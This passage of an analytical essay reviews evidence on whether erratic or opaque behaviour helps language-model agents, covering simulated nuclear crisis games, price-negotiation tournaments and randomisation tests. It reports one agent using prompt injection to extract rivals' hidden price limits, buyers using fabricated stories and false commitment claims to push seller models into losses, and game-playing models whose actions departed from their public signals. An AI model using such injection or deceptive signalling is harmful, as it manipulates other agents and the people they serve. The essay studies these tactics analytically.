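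The signal was hard for participants to miss. Sinaceur's sellers read the buyer's angry messages on a screen, and the scenario told Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents that the nuclear threat was real. In 1969, by contrast, Soviet officials had to guess what Nixon's alert was about.

The laboratory negotiations also ended with the deal, so participants had no reason to fear what an erratic counterpart would do afterwards. In the earlier table, the erratic threatener could extract a concession worth at most 10, because it was almost as likely to punish compliance as refusal. If the encounter ends when the target complies, it can extract a concession worth up to 50. Most of the case against erratic behaviour in the theory of threats therefore depends on the parties continuing to interact after the target complies.

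People who deal with each other repeatedly have time to find other responses. Rice Business notes that longer negotiations may call for a more measured approach. UIC Business' *When Supervisors Are Unpredictable, Employees Pay the Price* describes research linking erratic supervisors to emotional exhaustion, poor sleep and counterproductive behaviour among their staff. Those employees may well give way to the supervisor in any one conversation, but the effects on them later harm the organisation.

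Strangers in a laboratory have no reputations to protect. A student in a simulated phone sale need not worry that the next buyer will hear about a concession, whereas Eisenhower resisted Khrushchev partly because he thought backing down would damage America's position elsewhere.

Yip and Schweinsberg point out that earlier experiments on anger did not allow talks to end in an impasse, and that anger can make people want to retaliate. Such experiments can measure how much more an angry negotiator gets from each deal, but not how many deals fail because of the anger. Even people who are free to leave need an alternative, and Rice Business adds that mood swings probably will not sway someone who already has an attractive rival offer.

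Finally, despite the real discomfort, the stakes were small or imaginary. Giving up some profit in a classroom exercise is an easy way to end an unpleasant conversation. That is weak evidence that a government would give up a city, or that the MPs would vote the way they answered.

Laboratory experiments may sometimes be the better guide for AI agents. A shipper's agent and a carrier haggling over one load may never deal with each other again, and a contract limits what either can do after agreeing. But the carrier can often take another load instead, which should weaken the effect.

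### Whether software would give way

People can feel a loss of control when they face a machine, and the MPs' reluctance to defy an automated threat may be an example. It is less clear that an AI agent could produce this feeling by acting moody. Someone who knows the buyer is software has good reason to treat its anger as fake, and Côté's sellers became more demanding when they thought a buyer's anger was fake. An agent that calmly refuses to discuss its limit would be entirely predictable, yet it might make people feel just as powerless.

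A conventional bargaining program has no discomfort to relieve when the other side gets angry. It accepts an offer if the price falls within its limits, and an angry message changes nothing unless its designers have programmed it to treat anger as evidence that the other side will leave. Sinaceur advises human targets to set objectives beforehand, take a break and remember that the anger may be a show. Owners of programs such as Pactum's already follow the first piece of advice by fixing the program's limits in advance.

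Language models are harder to predict because they learned from human-written text, which includes many examples of people placating someone volatile. A model could reproduce that behaviour without feeling anything, so only tests against emotional or hostile counterparts can show whether the effect carries over to models. If it does, the developer can try to train it out, or require every price to be approved by a separate program that never reads the messages.

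## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

When Payne set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, no model chose a concession in 21 games, though each turn offered eight, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Erratic opponents therefore won no concessions from these models, whereas moody negotiators did win them from students in Sinaceur's study. But the models did win and lose territory, and some were much easier for rivals to read than others.

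### How the games worked

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against itself. One side led Alpha, a state with better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other led Beta, which had the larger army.

Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender through sanctions and ground offensives to all-out nuclear war. The program assigned each option a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the option's description. Limited sanctions counted as 20, a full-scale conventional assault as 80 and a first tactical nuclear strike as 450.

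Before acting, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move in writing. It then chose a public signal and a private action. The rival saw both only on the following turn, so signals served less as warnings than as a record of how closely the model's actions matched them. Each model could look up its rival's last five signals and actions. It also had a longer memory of occasions when the rival's actions had gone far beyond its signals.

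The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' numerical values. A lead of five points ended the game. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won. Actions at the nuclear levels, which start at 125 with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

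Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were given.

### Records and reputations

The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| Model | Open-ended games | Deadline games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

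Claude beat Gemini in five of six games, and the other two pairings each ended 3–3. Gemini's poor record therefore comes entirely from its games against Claude.

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. Each turn, the models also rated their rival's signals and its resolve, meaning how reliably it followed through on its stated aims.

| Model | Matched signal | Exceeded signal | Fell short of signal | Signals rated highly credible / not credible | Resolve rated highly credible / not credible |
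|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% / 8% | 46% / 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% / 9% | 51% / 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% / 21% | 26% / 20% |

Gemini came closest to being erratic. It did more than it had announced about as often as it did less, so a rival could not correct for its signals by assuming it would always do more or always do less. It described this as a strategy, and in one game it wrote privately, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait."

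Gemini seldom made conditional threats, though. Payne counted 285 threats such as "if you do this, we will do that", of which GPT-5.2 made 241, Claude 34 and Gemini ten. Rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of the 285, but Gemini's ten are too few to show whether a madman's threats work better than other people's. The study is therefore a weaker test of the madman theory than Gemini's remarks suggest.

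Claude's behaviour looked more like the result of a hidden rule. When it acted at a low level (below 200), it had announced something similar 84 per cent of the time. It went beyond its signal in 70 per cent of actions between 200 and 500, and in 60 per cent of those above 500. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. Claude threatened to destroy cities in about two-thirds of its games, but it never went further.

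Two features of the measurement weaken the claim about trust. First, the 50-point margin is too generous at the bottom of the scale, where the options are close together. A model that announced limited sanctions (20) and then shelled the border (60) would count as having kept its word. Second, the breakdown groups turns by what Claude did, but a rival needs to know what Claude tends to do after a given signal. A model that chose its signals and actions independently at random would also exceed its signal on most of its highest actions and fall short on most of its lowest. Claude clearly was not choosing at random, but these figures do not show that it set out to build trust.

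GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals most often, but its rivals did not see it as simply honest. In open-ended games it threatened often and did little. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 had "bluffed on nuclear posturing twice" and began exploiting this. Rivals could recognise GPT-5.2's restraint, which it maintained even when it was losing and had more nuclear power than its opponent.

### GPT-5.2's last three turns against Gemini

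GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint in one of the deadline games. It was behind on territory, the game was due to end at turn 20, and both sides believed that defeat meant the overthrow of their government.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Nuclear threat against enemy forces (350) | Full-scale conventional assault (80) |
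| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725), which an accident raised to all-out nuclear war (1,000) |

Before turn 19, Gemini noted its opponent's "consistent pattern of 'say-do' gaps" and forecast an all-out conventional effort (100). The game ended that turn with Gemini's destruction.

GPT-5.2 probably benefited from its reputation for restraint without having set out to exploit it, although Payne describes it as having "weaponized" that reputation. The record of earlier turns misled Gemini. GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was accurate, and Gemini could not see it in time anyway. The private reasoning that Payne quotes does not show GPT-5.2 planning a surprise. It called the strikes a "matching move" because it expected Gemini to launch its own nuclear campaign, and it worried about entering the last turn behind.

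Payne contradicts himself about how this game ended. In several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, both here and in another game against Gemini, but in his main text and an appendix he attributes both cases to accidents that raised choices of 725 and 950 to 1,000. The second version is more convincing. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 describes strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which fits the option at 725 but not an attack on cities. Both jumps are possible under the accident rule, since 1,000 is three steps above 725 and one step above 950. Payne also counts only one deliberate choice of all-out war in his summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026). Gemini made that choice on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to expect a first strike.

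### Which trait lost games

These results don't consistently favour either erratic or legible agents. The most erratic model did worst overall. The model whose restraint was easiest to read lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of its games with deadlines. The most successful model's actions usually matched its statements, except when those actions were at their most aggressive.

GPT-5.2's losses in open-ended games are the study's best evidence that being readable puts an agent at a disadvantage. But rivals could specifically predict that GPT-5.2 would not resist. Suppose a rival jumps from 80 to 175 and stays there. If GPT-5.2 remains at 80, the 95-point gap gains the rival territory every turn. If GPT-5.2 instead always copies its rival's previous action, the rival gains from the gap only once. The copying rule is just as predictable, but a rival can exploit it much less, even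 knowing it in advance.

No model in the tournament was both easy to read and certain to resist, so the games cannot fully separate the two explanations. The change under deadlines favours the one about resistance, because on the whole GPT-5.2 started winning when rivals came to believe that it would act. Its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in deadline games, level with Claude's. The share of ratings in which rivals judged its resolve highly credible rose from 43 to 67 per cent, the highest figure for any model in either condition.

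Surprise still helped in some of those wins. One turn before the end of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to a knockout victory. It took an earlier unfulfilled threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking" and forecast a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In a contest over mineral deposits, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had kept to its signals perfectly for five turns and expected more conventional fighting on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won all the deposits.

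An agent can gain from a surprise like this only if its earlier behaviour was predictable. GPT-5.2 also faced no later consequences for breaking its pattern, because the games ended there and its reputation did not carry over to the next one. A firm that negotiates with the same suppliers every year could not count on avoiding those consequences.

These surprises also work the opposite way from the madman theory. GPT-5.2 won because rivals treated it as less dangerous than it was and failed to prepare. Payne's scoring rule rewards this kind of surprise, since a player gains most when its rival chooses a much lower action on the same turn. In that respect the game is more like matching pennies than bargaining.

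The scoring rule also leaves out most of what makes coercion work between states. Territory is zero-sum, so every concession is a loss and no settlement is better for both sides than fighting. A target also has no reason to expect that giving in would end the pressure. A victory by all-out nuclear war still counts as a win, and GPT-5.2 won twice that way. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and little territory changed hands. Almost any government would prefer that outcome, but it earned no credit in the tournament.

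### How much 21 games can show

Each model played only 12 games against rivals. If every game were a coin toss, a given model would have about a 19 per cent chance of winning eight or more, so Claude's overall lead could easily be luck. The difference between GPT-5.2's records with and without deadlines is less likely to be luck. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance that all six of its wins came in its eight deadline games. Different opponents could explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.2 played mostly Claude without deadlines and mostly Gemini with them. But its record against Claude alone also improved, from 0–3 without deadlines to 3–0 with them.

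However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts of power, whereas the deadline games included an imminent first strike and a plot to overthrow the government. The instructions for the plot scenario even mentioned the nuclear taboo and urged leaders to consider "all options". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time. In one passage of his appendix, he reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, which would suggest that the deadline was the cause, but his list of open-ended games does not include that scenario.

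*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence. It had language models play a repeated game about whether to attack first, and varied the time horizon separately from the other conditions. When the models knew which round would be the last, every game ended in conflict. Standard theory predicts this by reasoning backward from the last round, the same reasoning that undermined the chain store's threats of a price war. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines may be due as much to this logic as to anything specific to the model.

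Accidents may also have decided games. They occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and could only make an action more aggressive. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that they produced two of the tournament's three all-out wars. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini in both. If those two games had gone the other way, Gemini would have finished at 6–6 and GPT-5.2 at 4–8. It is unclear whether they would have without the accidents, because Payne's main text says that accidents replace the chosen action, while the appendix calculates territory before applying them. Still, the ranking of the erratic model against the readable one depends on two games in which a random accident led to all-out war.

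Accidents cannot fully explain Gemini's inconsistency. They affected about 7 per cent of all actions and only made them more escalatory, while Gemini acted less escalatorily than it had signalled in a quarter of its turns.

The program gave models the chance to tell rivals when an escalation was unintended, but none did. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own accidental escalations had opened a "'madman' window" because Claude might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. But when Claude escalated by accident, GPT-5.2 attributed it to a "consistent escalation bias". An agent that escalates by accident may therefore come to seem aggressive rather than usefully unpredictable.

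The instructions may have prompted some of the erratic play. The profile of Beta's leader describes "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing" and lists "unpredictable" first among his traits. Alpha's intelligence briefing calls him erratic. Gemini was playing this leader and echoing his profile in several of the passages where it praised its own unpredictability. Claude also echoed the profile in that role, writing that its "unpredictable reputation" would keep its rival guessing.

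Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept the same style in both roles. The briefing cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, while Claude did so in 14 per cent of turns and Gemini in 29 per cent. But Payne does not give Gemini's match rate separately for each leader, so it is unclear how erratic Gemini was when instructed to be cautious and deliberate.

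He also reports how accurate each model's forecasts were, but not how hard each model was to forecast. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Gemini, the unpredictable model, was therefore also the worst at predicting others. That could explain its losses to Claude just as well as anything about its own signals could.

### Rules, roles and repeated questions

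The models' failure to concede has prompted a wider debate about the source of their aggression. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) attribute it to the training texts, because published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie add that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

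League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that escalation comes from the rules of the game instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis game in which the models set their own aims and wrote their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after the designers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and caution that they cannot say which difference from Payne's design mattered.

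If Payne's game scored only territory, that scoring made GPT-5.2's restraint a handicap. The blog post *Trigger-Happy AI?* similarly objects that no player gained anything by making peace. This matters for AI agents in business because their owners also decide what counts as success. An owner who rewards an agent only for the price in each deal, without counting lost suppliers, has set up something close to Payne's game.

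A model can also escalate as far as the rules allow and remain fairly easy to read, though the evidence here is a single game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play a dispute over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. In one game, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies.

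A larger study of newer models suggests that some of their unpredictability is not strategic. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to advise governments in 151 scenarios. They asked each question five times and shuffled the order of the answer options. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases.

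Of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 per cent) and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons (1.9 per cent). This somewhat resembles the swings in Payne's games, though it comes from a different version of Gemini and from single questions with no opponent to influence.

The assigned role mattered here too. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenarios were otherwise identical. That strengthens the suspicion that Beta's profile shaped how the models played him. The language of the instructions can also change the advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

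A firm that deploys such a model may therefore get an unpredictable agent without intending to. Rivals would struggle to predict the agent's next move, but so would the firm, because the agent might give different answers to the same test.

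## Language models bargaining over prices and deals

In Payne's nuclear games, neither side could leave, and any territory one side gained was lost by the other. Buyers and sellers usually both gain from a deal and can walk away, so an agent risks more by alienating the other side. Researchers have run hundreds of thousands of price negotiations between language models and told some of the agents to be ruthless, angry, desperate or absurd.

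### Warm agents and ruthless ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes an online competition that MIT researchers ran. The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents, tested them in practice rounds and revised them. In the final tournament, every agent negotiated with every other. Some negotiations covered only the price of a chair, while others covered a rental or employment contract, where both sides can gain by giving way on the issues that matter least to them. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over all rounds.

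The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warm agents got more for themselves than cold ones and left the other side more satisfied. But in rental and employment negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. They did better overall because fewer of their negotiations failed.

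When only the price of the chair was negotiable, however, dominant agents claimed more than submissive ones, even counting failed talks.

One entrant called its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics because only winning mattered. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well on every measure. Its instructions were to build rapport above all, and then to use whatever it learned to get "every drop of value".

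These results are correlations, since entrants chose their own wording, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other respects. The agents also had no history with each other that could affect the talks. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

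More fundamentally, neither score measures unpredictability. "The Art of the Deal" was consistently ruthless, and its opponents probably left because they could see that it was. The competition provides good evidence that hostility loses deals, but little evidence about agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### Hidden limits and hidden priorities

Two of the most successful agents relied on secrecy. One of them, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, sending text that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. It asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden. When the other agent later proposed something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" Making its opponents legible in this way helped it become one of the best agents at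 claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left.

The agent that earned the most points on the rental and employment contracts reasoned at length before negotiating and hid that reasoning from the other side. Its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition, so an agent can be both opaque and pleasant to deal with. Nobody tested the same agent with its reasoning exposed, so its success may owe more to the preparation than to the secrecy.

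An agent may lose little by revealing what it wants, as opposed to the worst terms it would accept. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date and colour. In some runs, the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. Sellers described those priorities accurately in their reasoning, then used them to accommodate the buyer. On average, buyers did better and sellers did worse than when neither side knew the other's priorities.

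A better negotiator would have used the list to charge more for what the buyer wanted most, so the result reflects a weakness in current models, and buyers can't count on it lasting.

Current models may also respond poorly to ordinary bargaining leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had models negotiate the sale of a house, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. The researchers varied the quality of each side's alternatives and the time pressure it faced, which should affect the price. But when GPT-4.1-nano played both sides with full details of the house, the median price was $235,000 whether the buyer's position was strong or weak. The models were small, and newer ones may do better. But a threat to walk away, however believable, will have little effect on an agent that ignores changes in what will happen if talks fail.

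Wording and opening offers may sway such an agent instead. Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price proposed predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' preferences did.

### Anger and changing moods

*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) tested whether emotional language affects how models bargain. The study assigned each buyer and seller one of five emotions, or none, and had them bargain over 350 products. Five older models each played both buyer and seller. The table shows the results for three of the six types of buyer.

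| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Seller's average price cut per round, relative to retail price |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| None | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 4.5% |

All the deal rates are low because in half the runs the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so no sensible deal was possible.

Sellers cut their prices twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, probably in part because talks with angry buyers lasted little more than half as long. But the angry buyers hardly ever took the better prices. Only the buyer could accept an offer or end the talks in this set-up, and angry buyers ended 87 per cent of their talks by rejecting the seller's offer.

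So the sellers did not retaliate against the anger. The instruction to be angry changed the buyer's decisions as well as its tone. Sinaceur's scripted students could act angry while making the same proposals as before, but a language model's decisions may change along with its tone. A firm that wants its agent to sound angry would have to let a separate program decide which offers to accept.

In that experiment, each agent's emotion stayed the same throughout. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) let a buyer's mood change every turn. The program drew each new mood from a table of the probabilities of moving from one mood to another, such as from anger to sadness. To improve the tables, the researchers had buyers with different tables negotiate. The program favoured the buyers that got large discounts quickly, recombined their mood sequences, made some random changes and repeated the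 process.

Buyers saved an average of 11.4 per cent of the asking price after one round of evolving the agents' moods and 41.7 per cent after five, when they almost always reached a deal. In all nine buyer-seller pairings of GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the evolved moods beat both a fixed emotion and no emotional instruction.

That effect is large, but inconsistency may not have caused it. The early buyers also changed mood and saved far less, which suggests that the particular sequence of moods mattered more than the fact that they changed. But Long and colleagues also varied a "temperature" setting. At the lowest setting, where moods followed a rigid pattern, buyers saved 18.1 per cent. At the highest, where moods were most volatile, they saved 41.5 per cent, although deals took about ten rounds instead of seven.

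This is probably the best evidence so far that volatility itself helps in bargaining between models. But a buyer at the low temperature setting may just have stayed in a mood that didn't work. The paper also describes the temperature in one place as controlling the randomness of the model's replies, so the setting may have changed more than the moods.

No study from 2026 appears to isolate the effect of inconsistency, for instance by comparing an agent whose moods alternate with one that expresses the same moods in a steady pattern, or an agent that withdraws offers with one that keeps them. There are only incidental observations, such as those in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), where agents with full information made an offer they declared final in 17 of 30 negotiations. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than in its previous proposal. The count doesn't show whether agents gained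 by these reversals.

A transcript in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* shows how such behaviour could pay. One side backed out of tentative deals that would have given it $40 and then $41, and asked for $43. The other agent had permission to go up to $42, so it consulted its user, who told it to try $42 once more and then accept $43. Backing out may have earned the first side an extra $3. The tactic could also fail, because someone who has seen an agreed price rise twice has reason to doubt that a third agreement will hold.

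### Absurd stories

Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research used Wikipedia to generate bargaining tactics much stranger than changing moods. A language model turned each of 2,500 articles into about a dozen tactics, for a total of roughly 30,000. An article on negotiation led to a "hostage crisis", in which the buyer asks the seller to name a ransom for the safe release of the coffee beans. Other tactics cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price of a bean at $2.

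The seller had ten beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 to spend. The researchers counted a loss whenever the seller accepted a deal that left it worse off than walking away. Selling all ten beans for $30 would leave it $10 worse off. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5 without special tactics, neither side made a losing deal. The researchers then gave the GPT-5 buyer the odd tactics and had it negotiate with three sellers.

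| Seller | Negotiations in which the seller made a loss |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

The result for GPT-5 is unlikely to be due to chance. If its true loss rate without the tactics were also 0.5 per cent, the probability of no losses in 1,000 runs would be below 1 per cent. The result for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary buyer, and a weak model may sell below cost even without the tactics.

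These rates are averages over all the tactics. A real attacker would keep only the ones that worked, and so might do considerably better than one success in 200.

Sellers resisted familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, and sometimes identified these tactics by name in their reasoning. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the odd stories worked because sellers had not learned to reject them.

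Several of the stories are false claims of commitment. In the "coin flip ultimatum", the buyer says a random number generator has set its price and that it cannot override the result. Nothing actually binds the buyer, and the seller cannot check the claim. If the claim were true, the buyer would resemble the program that always goes straight in Chicken. The tactic is also not a real mixed strategy, since the buyer only says it is acting at random.

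Even a genuine commitment by the buyer should not produce the losses in the table. A seller that is certain the buyer will never pay more than $3 should still refuse to sell for less than $4, because it does better by keeping the beans. The losses are mistakes by the seller, and a simple program that blocks any sale below cost would prevent them. The program would not stop a strange story from lowering the price from $6 to $4.10, and the loss rates do not show how often that happens.

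### Hostile sellers and trained buyers

Early work suggested that models were easy to manipulate with emotion. Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested tactics such as feigned desperation in NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games they published in 2024. Shah and colleagues report that such behavioural cues raised an agent's payoff by up to 20 per cent.

Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, ran a larger comparison, in which six models from that earlier generation traded an item over 1,737 rounds. The item cost the seller 40 units of play money, and the buyer would pay up to 60. Sellers with a competitive persona got 56.0 on average and cunning ones 55.1, compared with 47.5 for sellers with no persona. Competitive and cunning buyers also paid less than buyers with no persona. Toughness did not lead to more failures here, as draws, which include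 failed talks, were rarer for both personas than for agents without one.

The "desperate" persona comes closest to unpredictability, because its definition mentions unpredictable offers. Desperate buyers paid 46.7 on average, about 4 less than buyers with no persona, but desperate sellers gained nothing. The buyers' advantage probably came from pleading, because the agent's printed instructions were to beg and plead, with no mention of varying its offers.

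Neither project trained an agent to resist. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer by rewarding it for the money it saved. Its reward for a deal was

(buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost),

so a buyer with a budget of $50 who pays $35 for something that cost the seller $30 scores 0.75. Failing to agree scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1. (Where the budget is below the seller's cost, the formula is adjusted so that any deal scores below zero.)

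During training, the buyer first learned to make extremely low offers, which led to deadlock. It then made more moderate offers, and later became aggressive again while using more persuasion to keep the seller talking. It trained only against a neutral seller and was then tested against sellers told to beg, to insult and threaten, or to refuse nearly every offer. The table gives average rewards.

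| Seller | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

Before training, the buyer lost on average against all three difficult sellers. After training, it gained on average against each of them, although its training had included no such sellers. Training it to focus on price seems to have made it considerably more resistant to emotional pressure in general.

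Begging, which had looked effective in 2024, barely reduced GPT-5.4's reward, but insults still worked, cutting its reward by about two-thirds and the trained buyer's by about a third. The effect of insults conflicts with the MIT competition, where agents walked away from ruthless opponents. The buyers may explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues found that untrained models acting as buyers often put reaching an agreement ahead of getting a good price. The insulting seller may also have conceded less, which would explain part of the effect.

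The unyielding seller took the most from every buyer and was also the easiest to predict. This fits the theory of commitment better than the madman theory. However, the seller may not have profited overall, since an agent that refuses nearly every offer may lose many sales.

### Which kinds of unpredictability these studies test

The table matches each study to the closest of the five kinds of unpredictability: random choice, hidden aims, apparent indifference to harm, words that don't match actions, and unusual behaviour.

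| Study | Closest kind of unpredictability | Did the other side train against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | None for warmth and dominance; unusual behaviour for prompt injection | No, though entrants revised their agents between rounds |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Hidden aims | No |
| Luca and colleagues | None, since emotions were fixed | No |
| Long and colleagues | Random choice, but of mood and under a rule the seller could not see | No |
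| Huang and colleagues | Unusual behaviour, often with false claims | No |
| Jeon and colleagues | Words that differ from acts, for the cunning persona | No |
| Liu and colleagues | None; the unyielding seller is closer to commitment | The buyer trained, but only against a neutral seller |

None of them tests an agent that others believe is indifferent to its own losses. None trains the other side against the tactic either, so any conclusion about whether the advantages would survive such training rests partly on inference.

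The gains from mood changes look vulnerable to sellers that adapt. Long and colleagues bred their buyers against particular sellers and then tested them against the same sellers, which never adapted. Those buyers would have little to exploit in a seller that had learned to ignore tone, as Liu's buyer partly did. Absurd stories may keep working for longer, because after a developer trains a seller to reject 30,000 of them, an attacker can generate 30,000 more from other articles. Huang and colleagues left testing defences to later work.

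Secrecy about one's limit should last longest. No amount of training will let a seller deduce the exact figure in a buyer's private instructions, as long as the buyer has learned not to reveal it when asked in a message like Inject+Voss's.

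## Language models that must randomise or can read each other

A buyer's price limit is easy to keep secret because the owner sets it in private instructions. In a game like matching pennies, an agent has to hide its next move, so it must choose unpredictably every round. The minimax theorem guarantees that rivals can't exploit a player who makes these choices with the right probabilities. Current language models rarely randomise this well without help.

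### A lopsided game of matching pennies

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which one prize can be much larger than the rest. Row wants the two choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. With a basic stake of $10 and the largest prize that Foster used, the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
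|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| **Row: bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays top only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes it look attractive. If Row plays top with probability *p*, Column expects 20 − 10*p* dollars from left and 10 + 10*p* from right. These are equal only when *p* is one half, so Column can exploit any other mix. Row's own prizes do not appear in the calculation, so Row should still play top half the time if the $80 is raised to $800. Column would then play left less often.

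If Row always chooses top and Column knows it, Column chooses right every time. Column then gets $20 instead of its equilibrium average of $15, while Row gets $10 instead of $18.75.

Foster told the models that they would play once against another participant and did not mention randomising. In the version with the largest prize, the six models chose top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their answers after reasoning. People did no better in a 2001 experiment with the same game, in which 96 per cent chose top. Foster then repeated the test with an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1.

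The first three columns of figures describe the models' choices when they played Row with the largest prize. The last two show how much an opponent could earn above its equilibrium payoff by working out the best reply to half of a model's answers to a prompt and playing it against the other half. These gains are averages over both roles and all versions of the game.

| Model | Chose top, no tool | Chose top, with tool | Used the tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
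|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95% | 55% | 98% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% | 58% | 80% | 24% | 4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 53% | 92% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 74% | 55% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 78% | 38% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99% | 1% | 24% | 11% |

With the tool, the opponent's remaining gain against Haiku and Luna is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other four models can still be exploited, mostly because they do not use the tool when they need it. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98 per cent of its decisions when Row's two winning prizes were equal, but almost never as Row when one was larger. It seems to randomise to break ties.

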